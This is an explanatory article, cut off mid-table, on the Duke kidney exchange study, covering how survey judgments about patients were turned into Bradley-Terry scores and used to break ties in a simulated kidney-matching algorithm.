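# The Duke kidney exchange study: learning moral priorities from people and building them into an algorithm

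## What was the Duke project, and why did it start with kidneys?

The Duke kidney exchange study turned people's moral judgments about scarce organs into numbers for an allocation algorithm. A team at Duke University in North Carolina, with one colleague at the University of Maryland, carried it out between 2015 and 2020. They asked paid online respondents which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, calculated a score for each type of patient, and used the scores to break ties in a simulated exchange. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) gave the full account in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They presented the work as a proof of concept and did not advocate using their scores for real patients.

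Preference elicitation means finding out what people value by asking them questions or watching their choices. Aggregation means combining many people's differing judgments into one decision or one set of scores. Social choice theory is the study of rules for doing this, such as voting rules. In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from evidence about them, whereas older systems had their goals written by hand. It is debatable whether the Duke study counts as value learning.

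### How a kidney exchange works

Doctors treat serious kidney disease with dialysis or a transplant. Freedman (2017) points out in her undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, that a transplant usually causes less discomfort and works better, and that a kidney from a living donor does substantially better than one from a dead donor. A healthy person can live with one kidney, so a husband, sister or friend may offer the other, but the donor and patient are often incompatible. A donor with blood type O can give to anyone, but a patient with type O can take only from an O donor, and an AB donor can give only to an AB patient. Even when the blood types match, the patient may already have antibodies against the donor's tissue.

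A kidney exchange makes some of these offers usable. If donor 1 cannot give to patient 1 but can give to patient 2, and donor 2 can give to patient 1, the two patients can swap donors. Three patient-donor pairs can do the same in a ring. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a type O donor gives to a type O patient. That patient's type A donor gives to a type A patient, whose type AB donor gives to the type AB patient paired with the first donor.

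A donor whose friend already has a new kidney might back out, and nobody can compel them to go through with surgery. Exchanges therefore perform the operations in a ring at about the same time and limit each ring, typically to two, three or four pairs. In the US national exchange, each donor operation in a two-way or three-way swap must begin within 24 hours of the one before, according to *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), a policy notice from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes the country's transplant policy.

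A chain instead starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a patient in the pool without wanting one for anyone in return. That patient's own donor gives to the next patient, and so on. Patients in a chain normally receive a kidney before their own donors give one, so if someone drops out, the chain ends but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. The national rules therefore allow 21 days between a patient's transplant and the paired donor's operation. The last donor either gives to someone waiting for a deceased donor's kidney or becomes a "bridge donor", who continues the chain in a later round.

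The exchange pool is separate from the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors. Patients on that list need not bring a donor, and other rules decide their order. HealthDay's *High Hurdles Thwart Kidney Patients' Pursuit Of Life-Saving Transplants* (2026) put the list at nearly 90,000 people in the United States, eleven of whom die each day. Surgeons there perform roughly 28,000 kidney transplants a year, a small share of them from living donors, according to HealthDay's *Mistrust Fuels Drop in Deceased Organ Donations, Kidney Transplants* (2026). Exchanges help people on the list indirectly, since each patient who gets a kidney through a swap shortens it. The distinction also matters because the Duke study's surveys described the waiting list to respondents, but the study used the resulting scores in an exchange.

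### Why software chooses the matching

A matching is a set of swaps and chains that do not overlap, since each donor can give only once. A pool of 300 pairs could contain up to 44,850 two-way swaps and almost nine million three-way swaps. Incompatibility rules out most of these, but many remain, and the exchange must still work out which ones can be combined. Once an exchange allows three-way swaps, finding the best matching is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is sure to find it in reasonable time as the pool grows.

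Exchanges solve it in practice with an integer program, a standard form of optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. Each possible swap or chain c gets a variable x(c), which is 1 if the software selects c and 0 if it does not, and a weight w(c), the sum of the weights of the transplants in it. The software then solves:

maximise Σ w(c)·x(c), subject to Σ x(c) ≤ 1 for every pair, where the second sum runs over the swaps and chains that include that pair.

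If every transplant has weight 1, the software chooses the matching with the most transplants. In the ring of three described above, suppose the AB patient's pair could instead swap with a single pair with an O patient and an AB donor. With equal weights, the software must choose the ring, because it produces three transplants and the swap produces only two. The Duke team kept that rule throughout, so their scores never allow a preferred patient to displace two others.

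Equal weights still leave some choices open. Freedman and colleagues describe a pool of three patient-donor pairs. In one pair, the patient has type A blood and the donor has type B. In the other two, the patient has type B and the donor has type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so one patient with type B blood doesn't get a kidney. If the exchange doesn't rank patients, incidental details of the solver's code determine which one.

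### The committee's points

The US national exchange, which OPTN (2023) dates to 2010, does not use equal weights. Woodbury and Stewart, in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, a 2015 proposal from the network's Kidney Transplantation Committee, describe the procedure. Every possible match earns points from a table, and the software picks the set of exchanges with the highest total. The table then in force dated from 2006. The committee's revision won board approval in December 2015 and took effect on 24 October 2019. Some of the entries:

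| Feature of the match | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| Patient was under 18 at registration | 100 | 100 |
| Patient once donated an organ | 150 | 150 |
| Patient has blood type O | 0 | 100 |
| Patient's own donor has blood type AB | 0 | 500 |
| Patient's antibodies rule out 80–84% of donors | 125 | 125 |
| Patient's antibodies rule out practically all donors | 125 | 2,000 |
| Patient and new donor have no mismatch on three main tissue markers | 200 | 10 |
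| Patient's donor gave, but the patient's promised kidney never came | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Much of the table is meant to help pairs who are hard to match, but some of it is plainly moral, and it sets exactly how much each factor counts relative to the others. A day of waiting earns 0.07 points, so being a child counts as much as almost four years in the programme, and having once donated an organ counts as much as nearly six.

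Freedman and colleagues complained that the weights in most working exchanges are "often opaque" and that committees set them in an ad hoc way. "Opaque" seems unfair to the American case, since the table is public and Woodbury and Stewart gave reasons for each change, along with results from 136 past match runs that staff had replayed under 24 point schemes. "Ad hoc" fits better. The blood-type points were ordered by how hard each type is to match, but a subcommittee chose their size after seeing the results of three trial schedules. For patients with the most antibodies, it also tried a scale that ran above 10,000 points, and the results were nearly identical to those from the scale that stops at 2,000. As for whose values shaped the weights, the committee took public comments on a finished draft, and the survey behind the revision, which was sent to 1,350 transplant professionals, asked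 what kept hospitals from taking part.

The subcommittee also considered a more ambitious scheme in which software would learn the points from data about the pool, to serve goals the committee had chosen. It put the idea off, partly because nobody had yet worked out how to explain it to patients fully transparently. For the scheme, the proposal cited FutureMatch, a system by the computer scientists John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm. Dickerson was the Maryland member of the Duke team.

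### The grant and the people

The Duke project began as AI safety research, and its first plans did not centre on kidneys. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. The money came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, according to the institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke got $200,000 for a project titled "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence".

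Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, reprinted the team's aims. The team wrote that most AI systems decide solely by consequences, while people also care about rights, roles such as those in a family, past actions such as promises, and motives. The team would look for these morally relevant features in moral philosophy, in surveys and in patterns found by machine learning, and would weigh them using game theory and social choice theory. They also hoped that people would one day compare their own judgments with the machine's and notice where bias or inattention had misled them. The Duke team mostly asked people for their judgments, but other grants in the same programme funded work on learning preferences from behaviour. Owain Evans, for example, planned to infer what people want from the choices they make, allowing for their tendency to procrastinate and plan badly.

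By September 2016 the team had three lines of work, according to Kumar. The first used the methods behind online recommendations to predict how wrong people would rate an act on a five-point scale. It got 55 per cent of ratings right, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The second asked people when they would want a computer to make decisions, such as how to guide military drones or assign donated kidneys. Their willingness depended mainly on how capable they thought computers were, and less on worries about fairness or harm. The third was game theory. The surveys on which patients should come first started that autumn.

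Conitzer, a computer scientist who also held chairs in economics and philosophy, led the team with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. Dickerson brought experience with exchange algorithms. Rachel Freedman, then an undergraduate in computer science, wrote the thesis that first reported the patient surveys and became first author of the later papers. Bass Connections, a Duke programme that puts students on research teams, lists the kidney work first among the subprojects on its page *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*.

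They had different reasons for working on the project. Freedman argued in her thesis that a future superintelligence with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity, and she saw kidney matching as a small, present-day case of the problem of aligning machines with human values. According to Kumar, Conitzer did not expect rogue AI to be a realistic threat for a long time. He wanted systems that could make the hard moral choices people face every day.

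### Two routes to a moral machine

Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) first set out the team's theory in a short paper, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI research had gained a great deal from general methods, and that it would be a pity if machine morality had to consist of special rules for each application. They proposed two general methods that they thought could work together.

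One was to extend game theory, the mathematics of situations in which several parties' choices affect each other. Their main example was the trust game. Player 1 has $100 and may hand back any part of it to the experimenter, who triples that amount and gives it to player 2. Player 2 may then return some of the money to player 1. If player 1 hands back $50, player 2 gets $150, and if player 2 then returns $75, player 1 finishes with $125. Standard analysis works backwards. If player 2 cares only about money, player 2 will return nothing, so player 1, foreseeing this, gives nothing. Real people generally give in both roles.

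Conitzer and colleagues thought that keeping all the money is wrong because player 1 took a risk on player 2's behalf, so what player 2 owes depends on what happened earlier in the game. Simply assuming that players care about each other's welfare and solving the game again would leave this out. Solving the game and working out the obligations have to happen together. In earlier work, Conitzer and two co-authors had built a method that solves a game, adjusts each player's preferences in light of the solution, and repeats. In the trust game, player 2 comes to want player 1 to get back at least what she gave. The method covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened.

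Some moral distinctions do not show up in a game tree, a diagram of actions and payoffs. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it, in which case it will kill a different person. The two options are symmetric in the tree, yet many people think diverting the train is wrong. The paper's suggested fix was to label one action at each decision as the passive one.

The other method was to learn from human judgments. Researchers describe moral problems by their features, collect people's verdicts, and train a program to predict verdicts on new cases. In kidney allocation, the features might include how likely the patient's body is to reject the kidney and how urgently the patient needs it. It is hard to decide which features should count, such as whether a patient once gave a large sum to medical research. Since people will disagree, one could build a model of each person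 and combine the models' predictions by vote.

A standing objection is that a machine trained on human verdicts can never be morally better than humans. Conitzer and colleagues replied that pooling many people's views can cancel out individual mistakes, so the group may judge better than any of its members, and that a program might reveal principles nobody had noticed. But pooling doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares. Conitzer had given an example himself in the interview that Kumar reports, saying that the same survey a hundred years ago would have produced far more racist and sexist answers.

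### Why a hybrid, and why kidneys

The kidney study had its algorithm learn moral priorities from people, with one restriction. Researchers in machine ethics distinguish between top-down and bottom-up approaches. In a top-down approach, programmers give a machine a moral theory, and the machine applies it to the facts. Freedman and colleagues saw little hope in this because philosophers disagree about which theory is right, the theories are too vague to program, and a harmless-sounding rule such as "minimise harm" might lead a computer to calculate that killing everyone now would minimise harm in the long run.

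In a bottom-up approach, a machine learns from examples, somewhat as a child does. But it may rely on surface features that happen to fit its training cases, and then fail on new ones. It may also be unable to show why an act is wrong, so people have no justification for a controversial decision and no way to check whether the system is working.

The Duke team's hybrid method first asked people which facts about a patient should count, then asked other people to choose between patients described by those facts. Limiting the model to these facts keeps it small enough to read and excludes traits that most people reject. A model that is never given race cannot learn to use it directly, though the team conceded that subtler bias could still get in.

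How much theory this adds is debatable. Freedman's thesis and the Bass Connections page both call essentially the same procedure "bottom-up", and the word "hybrid" came later. But the filter on features is useful because it lets people's considered view of what should matter overrule habits that might show up in their choices. It suits a narrow domain where most people can agree on what is relevant, and would be much harder to apply to morality at large.

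Freedman and colleagues gave three reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. The decision may have to be made too fast for a human, as when a self-driving car is about to crash. It may be too minor to need a person's attention, even though many such decisions together matter a great deal, as with choosing which online advertisement to show. Or it may involve a computation that people cannot do. The third reason applies to kidney exchange. There is time to think, and each decision is important, but no committee can search through the possible matchings by hand.

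The computer has to do the searching, but people can still set the weights beforehand, as the national committee does. The Duke team proposed changing where the weights come from. They also thought that AI researchers should not simply accept the weights they are given, because researchers are well placed to see the consequences and share responsibility for them.

Kidney exchange was also a practical place to start. The moral problem was real, because algorithms were already deciding who got matched, and the choice depends on only a few facts about each patient. Freedman contrasted this with self-driving cars, where different manufacturers, or even different drivers, might each follow their own policy on whom to protect in a crash. A national exchange needs a single policy for everyone, so somebody has to combine many people's views into one.

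The main dates are:

- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute awards the $200,000 grant.
- **Autumn 2016 to summer 2017:** The team runs its patient surveys online.
- **2017:** Conitzer and colleagues publish the frameworks paper at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Freedman submits her thesis, with survey results and patient scores but no simulations.
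- **2018:** The team presents a conference version of the kidney study at AAAI.
- **2020:** The journal *Artificial Intelligence* publishes the full article, including the simulations.

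## What did people say should count, and how were their choices scored?

The Duke team ran both of its surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team drew its list of patient features from the first survey and based the scores on the choices people made in the second.

### Choosing the features

One hundred people took the first survey for 85 cents each. They read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined that a country was writing a policy for it. They then answered two questions, reproduced in Freedman's thesis, about which factors the policy "morally ought to take into account" and which it "morally ought NOT to take into account". They had to name at least four factors of each kind in their own words and give a reason for each. The team left the questions open-ended so that its own assumptions would not determine which factors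 were listed.

Two researchers sorted the answers into categories independently. They threw out facts that the national exchange's algorithm already uses, such as medical compatibility. They kept a category only if it came up more often as something that ought to count than as something that ought not. Freedman and colleagues list the eight that passed:

| Category | What it covers | Ought to count | Ought not |
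|---|---|---|---|
| Age | How old the patient is | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioural | Things people see as under the patient's control, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general | Conditions that people see as involuntary and that have nothing to do with the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | Whether anyone, such as a child, depends on the patient | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | Whether the patient has one | 9 | 4 |
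| Expected future | Length and quality of life after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | What the patient has done for others | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | Mental readiness for surgery and recovery | 6 | 0 |

Only the first three went into the second survey, because the count drops from 44 to 18 after the third. That is a sensible cutoff for a short list, but the counts mostly measure what came to mind. Of the 23 answers that mentioned dependents, 18 (78 per cent) favoured counting them, not far below the 83 per cent for general health. Freedman and colleagues admit that a question about health policy steers people towards medical answers, and that perhaps 30 of the hundred respondents would have said yes to criminal record if asked directly. Freedman's thesis reports that 69 per cent of respondents wanted criminal record included, but that figure is nine of the thirteen answers that mentioned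 it, and most of the hundred respondents did not.

Both questions also used age as their example, telling respondents that some people may think the policy should (or should not) consider it. The team wanted to steer people towards specific facts about individual patients, and chose age because it had come up often in informal trials and already plays some part in US allocation. Freedman and colleagues accept that the example probably raised the number of people who mentioned age. But it appeared in both questions, so it doesn't explain the 80-to-10 split well. Even if the example doubled the number of people who said age should count, age would still have made the top three without it.

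According to Freedman and colleagues, most respondents did not find race an acceptable basis for priority, so the second survey did not state patients' races. The article gives counts only for the categories that were kept, so readers cannot tell how many people rejected race and how many just didn't think of it.

Even with race left out, the remaining features can act as proxies for it. Skin cancer is far more common among white Americans than among Black Americans, and heavy drinking is more common among men than among women, so giving lower priority to patients with either would affect some groups more than others, even though nobody meant to rank those groups. Respondents may also fill in details that the description omits. Someone who reads that a patient has five drinks a day may imagine a man, or a poor man, and choose partly on that basis. As one precaution, the team told respondents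 that both patients came from the same neighbourhood. Freedman and colleagues left the rest of the problem to future work. In her thesis, Freedman thought that keeping racial bias out of such an algorithm would require a separate supervisory system.

### Eight patients, 28 choices

For the second survey, the team gave each feature two values. Patients were either "30 years old" or "70 years old", had either "1 alcoholic drink per month" or "5 alcoholic drinks per day" before diagnosis, and had either "no other major health problems" or "skin cancer in remission".

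The younger patient was 30 rather than 20 because a 20-year-old drinker would be breaking American law, which might have affected the answers. The drinking happened before diagnosis because a patient who drinks afterwards cannot stay on the waiting list. The study used skin cancer because it is well known, unrelated to the kidneys, and may or may not be fatal.

Three features with two values each make eight patient profiles. Each has a three-letter code: Y or O for young or old, R or F for rare or frequent drinking, and H or C for healthy or cancer in remission. For example, YRH is a young, healthy patient who rarely drinks. Respondents saw only the description and arbitrary initials, such as "Patient W.A."

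The 289 respondents imagined that a kidney had just become available and that they had to choose between two patients. Both patients had joined the list at the same time and were compatible with the kidney. Each respondent got a dollar and judged all 28 possible pairs in random order, for a total of 8,092 choices. Half of the respondents saw the two patients in one order on the screen, and half saw the reverse.

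Participants could not pass or call a tie, which matters because people sometimes want to. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found this when it compared people's choices with those of language models, which rarely chose a coin flip when offered one.

Respondents took seven minutes on average, which leaves at most 15 seconds per pair. The fastest finished in a minute and a half, or about three seconds per pair. The journal article calls the sample "very diverse", pointing to its range of ages, political views and education. The thesis is blunter: almost half the participants were between 26 and 35, almost three-quarters were white, and their demographics did not match the country's. (Whether such a group should have any say over organs is a separate question from what it chose.)

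Each profile appeared in 2,023 choices. The shares below follow from the counts in Freedman's thesis:

| Profile | Age | Drinking | Other health | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YRH | 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1,901 | 94.0% |
| YRC | 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 1,554 | 76.8% |
| YFH | 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 1,278 | 63.2% |
| ORH | 70 | Rare | Healthy | 1,135 | 56.1% |
| YFC | 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 880 | 43.5% |
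| ORC | 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 734 | 36.3% |
| OFH | 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 480 | 23.7% |
| OFC | 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 130 | 6.4% |

Freedman concluded that respondents cared most about age, then drinking, then general health. The counts for individual pairs mostly support this. When general health was the same, respondents chose a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker 63 per cent of the time. They chose a light drinker with cancer over a healthy heavy drinker of the same age 69 per cent of the time.

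When two patients differed in only one respect, respondents preferred the lighter drinker 96 per cent of the time, the younger patient 93 per cent and the cancer-free patient 90 per cent. So drinking was slightly more decisive than age when each was the only difference, but age outweighed drinking when the two conflicted. Perhaps a few people refuse to hold age against anyone, while those who do consider age give it a lot of weight. The gap between 96 and 93 per cent is small, so I would not conclude much from it.

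The waiting-list setting may also have shaped the answers. The survey described both patients as having no compatible friend or relative willing to donate, so respondents had no donors to consider. A respondent might think that a 70-year-old whose wife is giving up a kidney has a stronger claim than a 70-year-old waiting alone. Perhaps this effect cancels out when both patients bring a donor, but the survey provides no way to check.

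An exchange also chooses between whole sets of transplants, whereas respondents chose who should get a single kidney. They never had to say whether two patients of one type should come before three of another. Freedman and colleagues thought it would be wrong to use the answers for such trade-offs, so they used the scores only to break ties.

### How the Bradley-Terry model works

The team scored the profiles with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper and which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile i has a positive score p(i), and the model gives the chance that a respondent picks i over j as:

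P(i over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

A profile with twice another's score should therefore be chosen over it two-thirds of the time. Only the ratios between scores affect the predictions, so the team fixed the score of YRH at 1 and measured the others against it.

To find the scores, the software uses maximum likelihood: it searches for the values that would make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible. In the 2018 conference version of the study, Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with just two answers. One respondent picks profile 1 over profile 2, and the next picks profile 2 over profile 1. The probability of getting both answers is

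p(1)/(p(1) + p(2)) × p(2)/(p(1) + p(2)) = p(1)p(2) / (p(1) + p(2))²

This is largest when p(1) and p(2) are equal, so one win each leads to equal scores, as it should.

The journal article works through a case with three patients, a, b and c. A hundred people judge each pair. They pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. Adding up the wins gives 135 for a, 95 for b (37 against a and 58 against c) and 70 for c. Multiplying together the probabilities of all 300 answers gives the likelihood:

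L = p(a)¹³⁵ · p(b)⁹⁵ · p(c)⁷⁰ / [(p(a) + p(b)) · (p(a) + p(c)) · (p(b) + p(c))]¹⁰⁰

With p(a) fixed at 1, L is largest when p(b) is about 0.57 and p(c) about 0.40. Putting those scores back into the model gives these predictions:

- **a over b:** 1 / 1.57 = 0.64, against 0.63 in the data.
- **a over c:** 1 / 1.40 = 0.71, against 0.72.
- **b over c:** 0.57 / 0.97 = 0.59, against 0.58.

The fit is close but not exact, because two adjustable scores must fit three results. The odds of a beating b were 63 to 37, or 1.70, and the odds of b beating c were 58 to 42, or 1.38. In this model odds multiply, so a should beat c with odds of about 2.35, or about 70 times in a hundred. It actually won 72 times, so the fitted scores are slightly off for all three pairs.

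The formula for L also shows that the scores depend only on how often each pair met and each patient's total number of wins, not on whom a patient beat. When every pair meets equally often, as in the Duke survey, the profile with more wins always gets the higher score. Ranking the eight profiles by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by share of choices, and the model adds the size of the gaps between them.

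### What the real scores predict

With YRH at 1, the other scores were 0.236 for YRC, 0.103 for YFH, 0.070 for ORH, 0.036 for YFC, 0.024 for ORC, 0.011 for OFH and 0.003 for OFC. Comparing the predictions from these scores with the counts in Freedman's thesis shows how well the model describes particular choices.

The model predicts a probability of 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) = 0.60 that a respondent will choose YFH, the young heavy drinker, over ORH, the old light drinker. This is close to the survey result, where 62 per cent chose YFH. The model is less accurate for YRH against YRC, where it predicts 1 / 1.236 = 0.81, but 89 per cent of respondents chose YRH, the patient without cancer.

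The scores are least accurate for ORH against YFC. They imply that 66 per cent of people, or 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.036), should prefer the old patient with no other problems (ORH) to the young heavy drinker with cancer (YFC), but YFC won by 151 to 138. ORH has the higher score because it did much better against the other six profiles, winning 997 of those contests to YFC's 729. An algorithm using the scores would therefore put ORH first, even though a narrow majority of the people who compared the two chose YFC.

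The model overestimates agreement at the extremes. It predicts that 99.7 per cent of people would choose YRH over OFC, but 14 of the 289 respondents, about 5 per cent, gave the kidney to OFC. They may have clicked carelessly, been in a hurry, or believed that the worst-off patient should come first. The researchers asked respondents afterwards what strategy they had used, but the thesis does not report their answers.

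These mismatches raise the question of whether people combine features the way a scoring model assumes. A single set of scores can also hide how much people disagree, since a 151-to-138 split and a near-unanimous choice both give one profile a higher score than the other. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), replaced the single set of scores with a distribution that reflects differences between respondents.

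The scores look more precise than they are. Freedman and colleagues print them to nine decimal places and give no margins of error. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a guide to the software the team used, explains that the usual calculation assumes all the contests are independent. But each respondent made 28 choices, and someone who favours the young in one pair will probably do so in the next. The 8,092 choices therefore contain less information than they would if each had come from a different person.

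Freedman's thesis provides a rough check on this, because she also calculated the scores separately for the two orders in which the patients appeared on the screen. The ranking was the same for both. She noted that no score differed by more than 0.016 and concluded that order had little effect. But the absolute difference is misleading for the low-scoring profiles, because it is the ratios that count. The score for ORH was 0.065 in one order and 0.075 in the other, a difference of about 16 per cent. That is small compared with the gaps between most profiles, but it makes the later decimal places meaningless.

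### What a score measures

A score measures how reliably people choose one profile over the others, not how much more they think that patient's life is worth. YRH scores more than four times as high as YRC because very few people preferred anyone else to YRH. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving YRH four times as important.

If a thousand people were offered a choice between $101 and $100, nearly all of them would take the $101. The Bradley-Terry model would then give the larger sum an enormous score relative to the smaller one, even though it is worth only 1 per cent more. If everyone took the $101, the estimated ratio between the scores would be infinite. Similarly, the gap in scores would be bigger if all respondents slightly preferred light drinkers than if some cared passionately about drinking and the rest didn't care at all.

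This complicates even tie-breaking, because the algorithm adds up the scores of everyone in a matching. Suppose two matchings each save two patients. The first saves a YRH patient and an OFC patient, whose scores total 1.003. The second saves two YRC patients, whose scores total 0.473. The algorithm picks the first, mainly because YRH's score is so large. If the scores were evenly spaced, from 8 points for the top profile down to 1 for the bottom, the first matching would have 9 points and the second 14, so the algorithm would pick the second. No respondent faced a choice like this, so the survey results don't establish which answer is right. Freedman and colleagues knew that the scores might not be suitable as weights, and their simulations suggested that the size of the gaps between scores makes little difference to who gets matched overall.

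### Scores built from the three features

The team called the scores discussed so far "direct" scores. Each profile has its own, and no rule relates one profile's score to another's. The team also calculated "attribute-based" scores, in which every profile's score depends on three numbers, one for each feature.

Freedman and colleagues describe the attribute-based score as a linear function of the features, but according to *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, the software models the logarithm of the score as that linear function. Adding effects on the logarithmic scale means multiplying them on the ordinary one. If heavy drinking multiplies a patient's score by one fraction and cancer multiplies it by another, having both should multiply it by the product of the two.

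The printed attribute-based scores do not follow this pattern. The table gives 0.291 for YFH, who differs from the top profile only in drinking, and 0.132 for YRC, who differs only in having had cancer. YFC differs in both ways, so its score should be 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038, but the table prints 0.089. The expected 0.038 appears one row higher, beside ORH, and matches the product to all eight printed decimal places.

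| Profile | Number | Direct | Attribute-based, as printed | Attribute-based, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YRH | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| YRC | 3 | 0.236 | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| YFH | 2 | 0.103 | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| ORH | 5 | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| YFC | 4 | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| ORC | 7 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| OFH | 6 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| OFC | 8 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

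The last column, which is not from the article, swaps the values of profiles 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. Swapping only 4 and 5 would make the multiplication work, but cancer would still count for more than heavy drinking. That contradicts the raw choices, in which respondents picked YRC over YFH by 201 to 88. With all three swaps, the column agrees with both the model and the choices.

Somebody probably sorted the rows of the table without sorting the attribute-based values with them. The rows run in order of popularity, so the profile numbers go 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 8. But the printed attribute-based values, read from top to bottom, are exactly what the model should give for profiles 1 to 8 in numerical order. The 2018 conference version has the same values in the same places, and the journal article repeats them without comment. The evidence for a misprint is only arithmetic on the published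 figures, but it is hard to see what else would produce this pattern.

As printed, the table suggests that respondents minded skin cancer in remission more than heavy drinking, and that being 70 cuts a patient's score to about a twenty-sixth. After the correction, heavy drinking counts against a patient more than cancer does. Being 70 cuts the score to about an eleventh, heavy drinking to a little over an eighth, and cancer to a little over a quarter. These figures depend on the levels the team picked for each feature. Comparing ages 30 and 40, or one drink a month and one a day, might have put the features in a different order.

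The corrected attribute-based scores also rank all eight profiles exactly as the direct scores do, and most of the values are close. The attribute-based model gets these similar results with three numbers instead of seven, which would be useful in a real exchange. Freedman and colleagues say a working system would need more than two values for features such as age, and the number of profiles grows quickly. Ten features with two values each would make 1,024 profiles and more than half a million pairs, far too many to ask anyone about, but an attribute-based model would need only ten numbers. With only eight profiles, the team did not need this shortcut. The simulations used the direct scores, so the misprint did not affect them.

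## How did the scores change who was matched?

The Duke team's software uses the scores only to break ties. It solves the matching problem once to find the largest possible number of transplants, and again to decide who gets them.

### Solving the problem twice

The first time, every transplant has a weight of 1. The integer program returns a matching with as many patients as possible, and the software records that number as Q. The second time, each transplant is worth the score of the patient who receives the kidney, and an extra constraint keeps the number of patients from falling below Q:

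maximise Σ s(c)·x(c), subject to:

- Σ x(c) ≤ 1 for every pair, summing over the swaps and chains that include that pair
- Σ n(c)·x(c) ≥ Q, summing over all swaps and chains
- x(c) = 0 or 1 for every swap or chain c

Here s(c) is the sum of the scores of the patients in c, and n(c) is the number of patients in c. The donor's age and health don't affect the scores. In her thesis, Freedman wrote the extra constraint with an equals sign, which is equivalent because no matching has more than Q patients.

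In the pool of three pairs described earlier, a type A patient with a type B donor can swap with either of two type B patients who have type A donors. Q is 2. Suppose the type A patient is YRC (young, light drinker, cancer in remission), one type B patient is YFH (young, heavy drinker, healthy) and the other is ORH (old, light drinker, healthy). Matching YFH gives a total of 0.236 + 0.103 = 0.339, and matching ORH gives 0.236 + 0.070 = 0.306, so YFH gets the kidney. The type A patient's score makes no difference because that patient is in both matchings.

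Freedman drew a larger example with six pairs. Two swap with each other, and the other four can form either of two rings of three. The rings share two pairs, so only one can go ahead. Either way, five patients get a kidney, and the scores determine which patient is left out.

In the four-pair pool from the first section, the scores don't affect who is matched. An AB patient with an O donor can join a ring that also saves an O patient and an A patient, or can swap with a single O patient who has an AB donor. Suppose that single patient is YRH, with a score of 1, and the two others in the ring are both OFC, with 0.003 each. Leaving out the AB patient, who gets a kidney in both cases, the swap's total score is 1 and the ring's is 0.006. But the software must choose the ring, because Q is 3 and the swap saves only two people. Freedman and colleagues give only blood types for these pools, so the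 scores in both examples are illustrative.

### Five simulated years

Freedman and colleagues tested the scores' effect over time in a simulated exchange, which they built from tools that Dickerson and Sandholm had developed. Each day some pairs joined the pool, some left, and the software looked for a matching among those present. Unmatched pairs stayed for the next day. The simulated pairs resembled those in the US national exchange where possible, and the general US population otherwise.

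Each match had a 50 per cent chance of going ahead. In real exchanges, many planned transplants fall through because a late test shows that donor and patient are incompatible, a surgeon turns down the organ, or the logistics don't work out.

The team ran 20 simulations of five years each with the standard algorithm, which breaks ties arbitrarily, and with the version that uses scores. Both matched about 61.7 per cent of the pairs that entered the pool. The constraint alone guarantees only that the two versions match the same number of patients when given the same pool on the same day. They may leave different patients unmatched, which would make the next day's pools differ, so favouring some patients today could have reduced the number of transplants later.

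The scores changed who was matched but not the total number of matches. The standard algorithm matched each profile about 62 per cent of the time. With the scores, patients with the top profile, YRH, were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one, OFC. As the team had predicted, the three highest-scoring profiles were matched substantially more often than under the standard algorithm, and the three lowest substantially less often.

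*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* repeated the test with 50 runs to compare the single-score algorithm with a newer version that samples from many people's preferences. Again, about 62 per cent of patients were matched overall, and the single-score algorithm "almost always" matched YRH patients. If OFC patients were matched about half as often, around half of them still got a match, so a low score made a match much less likely but did not rule it out.

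Q counts planned transplants, so the matching with the highest Q may not save the most people. The article applies its 50 per cent chance to "matches" and doesn't say whether a longer ring is more likely to fail. Suppose each transplant independently has a chance p of going ahead, and one failure stops the whole ring. A ring of three then produces 3p³ transplants on average and a two-way swap produces 2p², so the ring is better only if p is more than two-thirds. With p at one-half, the ring averages 0.375 transplants and the swap 0.5, so a rule that always picks the ring would lead to fewer transplants. This calculation is not in the article, and real exchanges may be able to repair a broken ring.

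### Why hard-to-match pairs felt the effect

In a second experiment, again with 20 runs of five years, Freedman and colleagues recorded blood types and divided the pairs into four classes:

| Class | Blood types, patient first |
|---|---|
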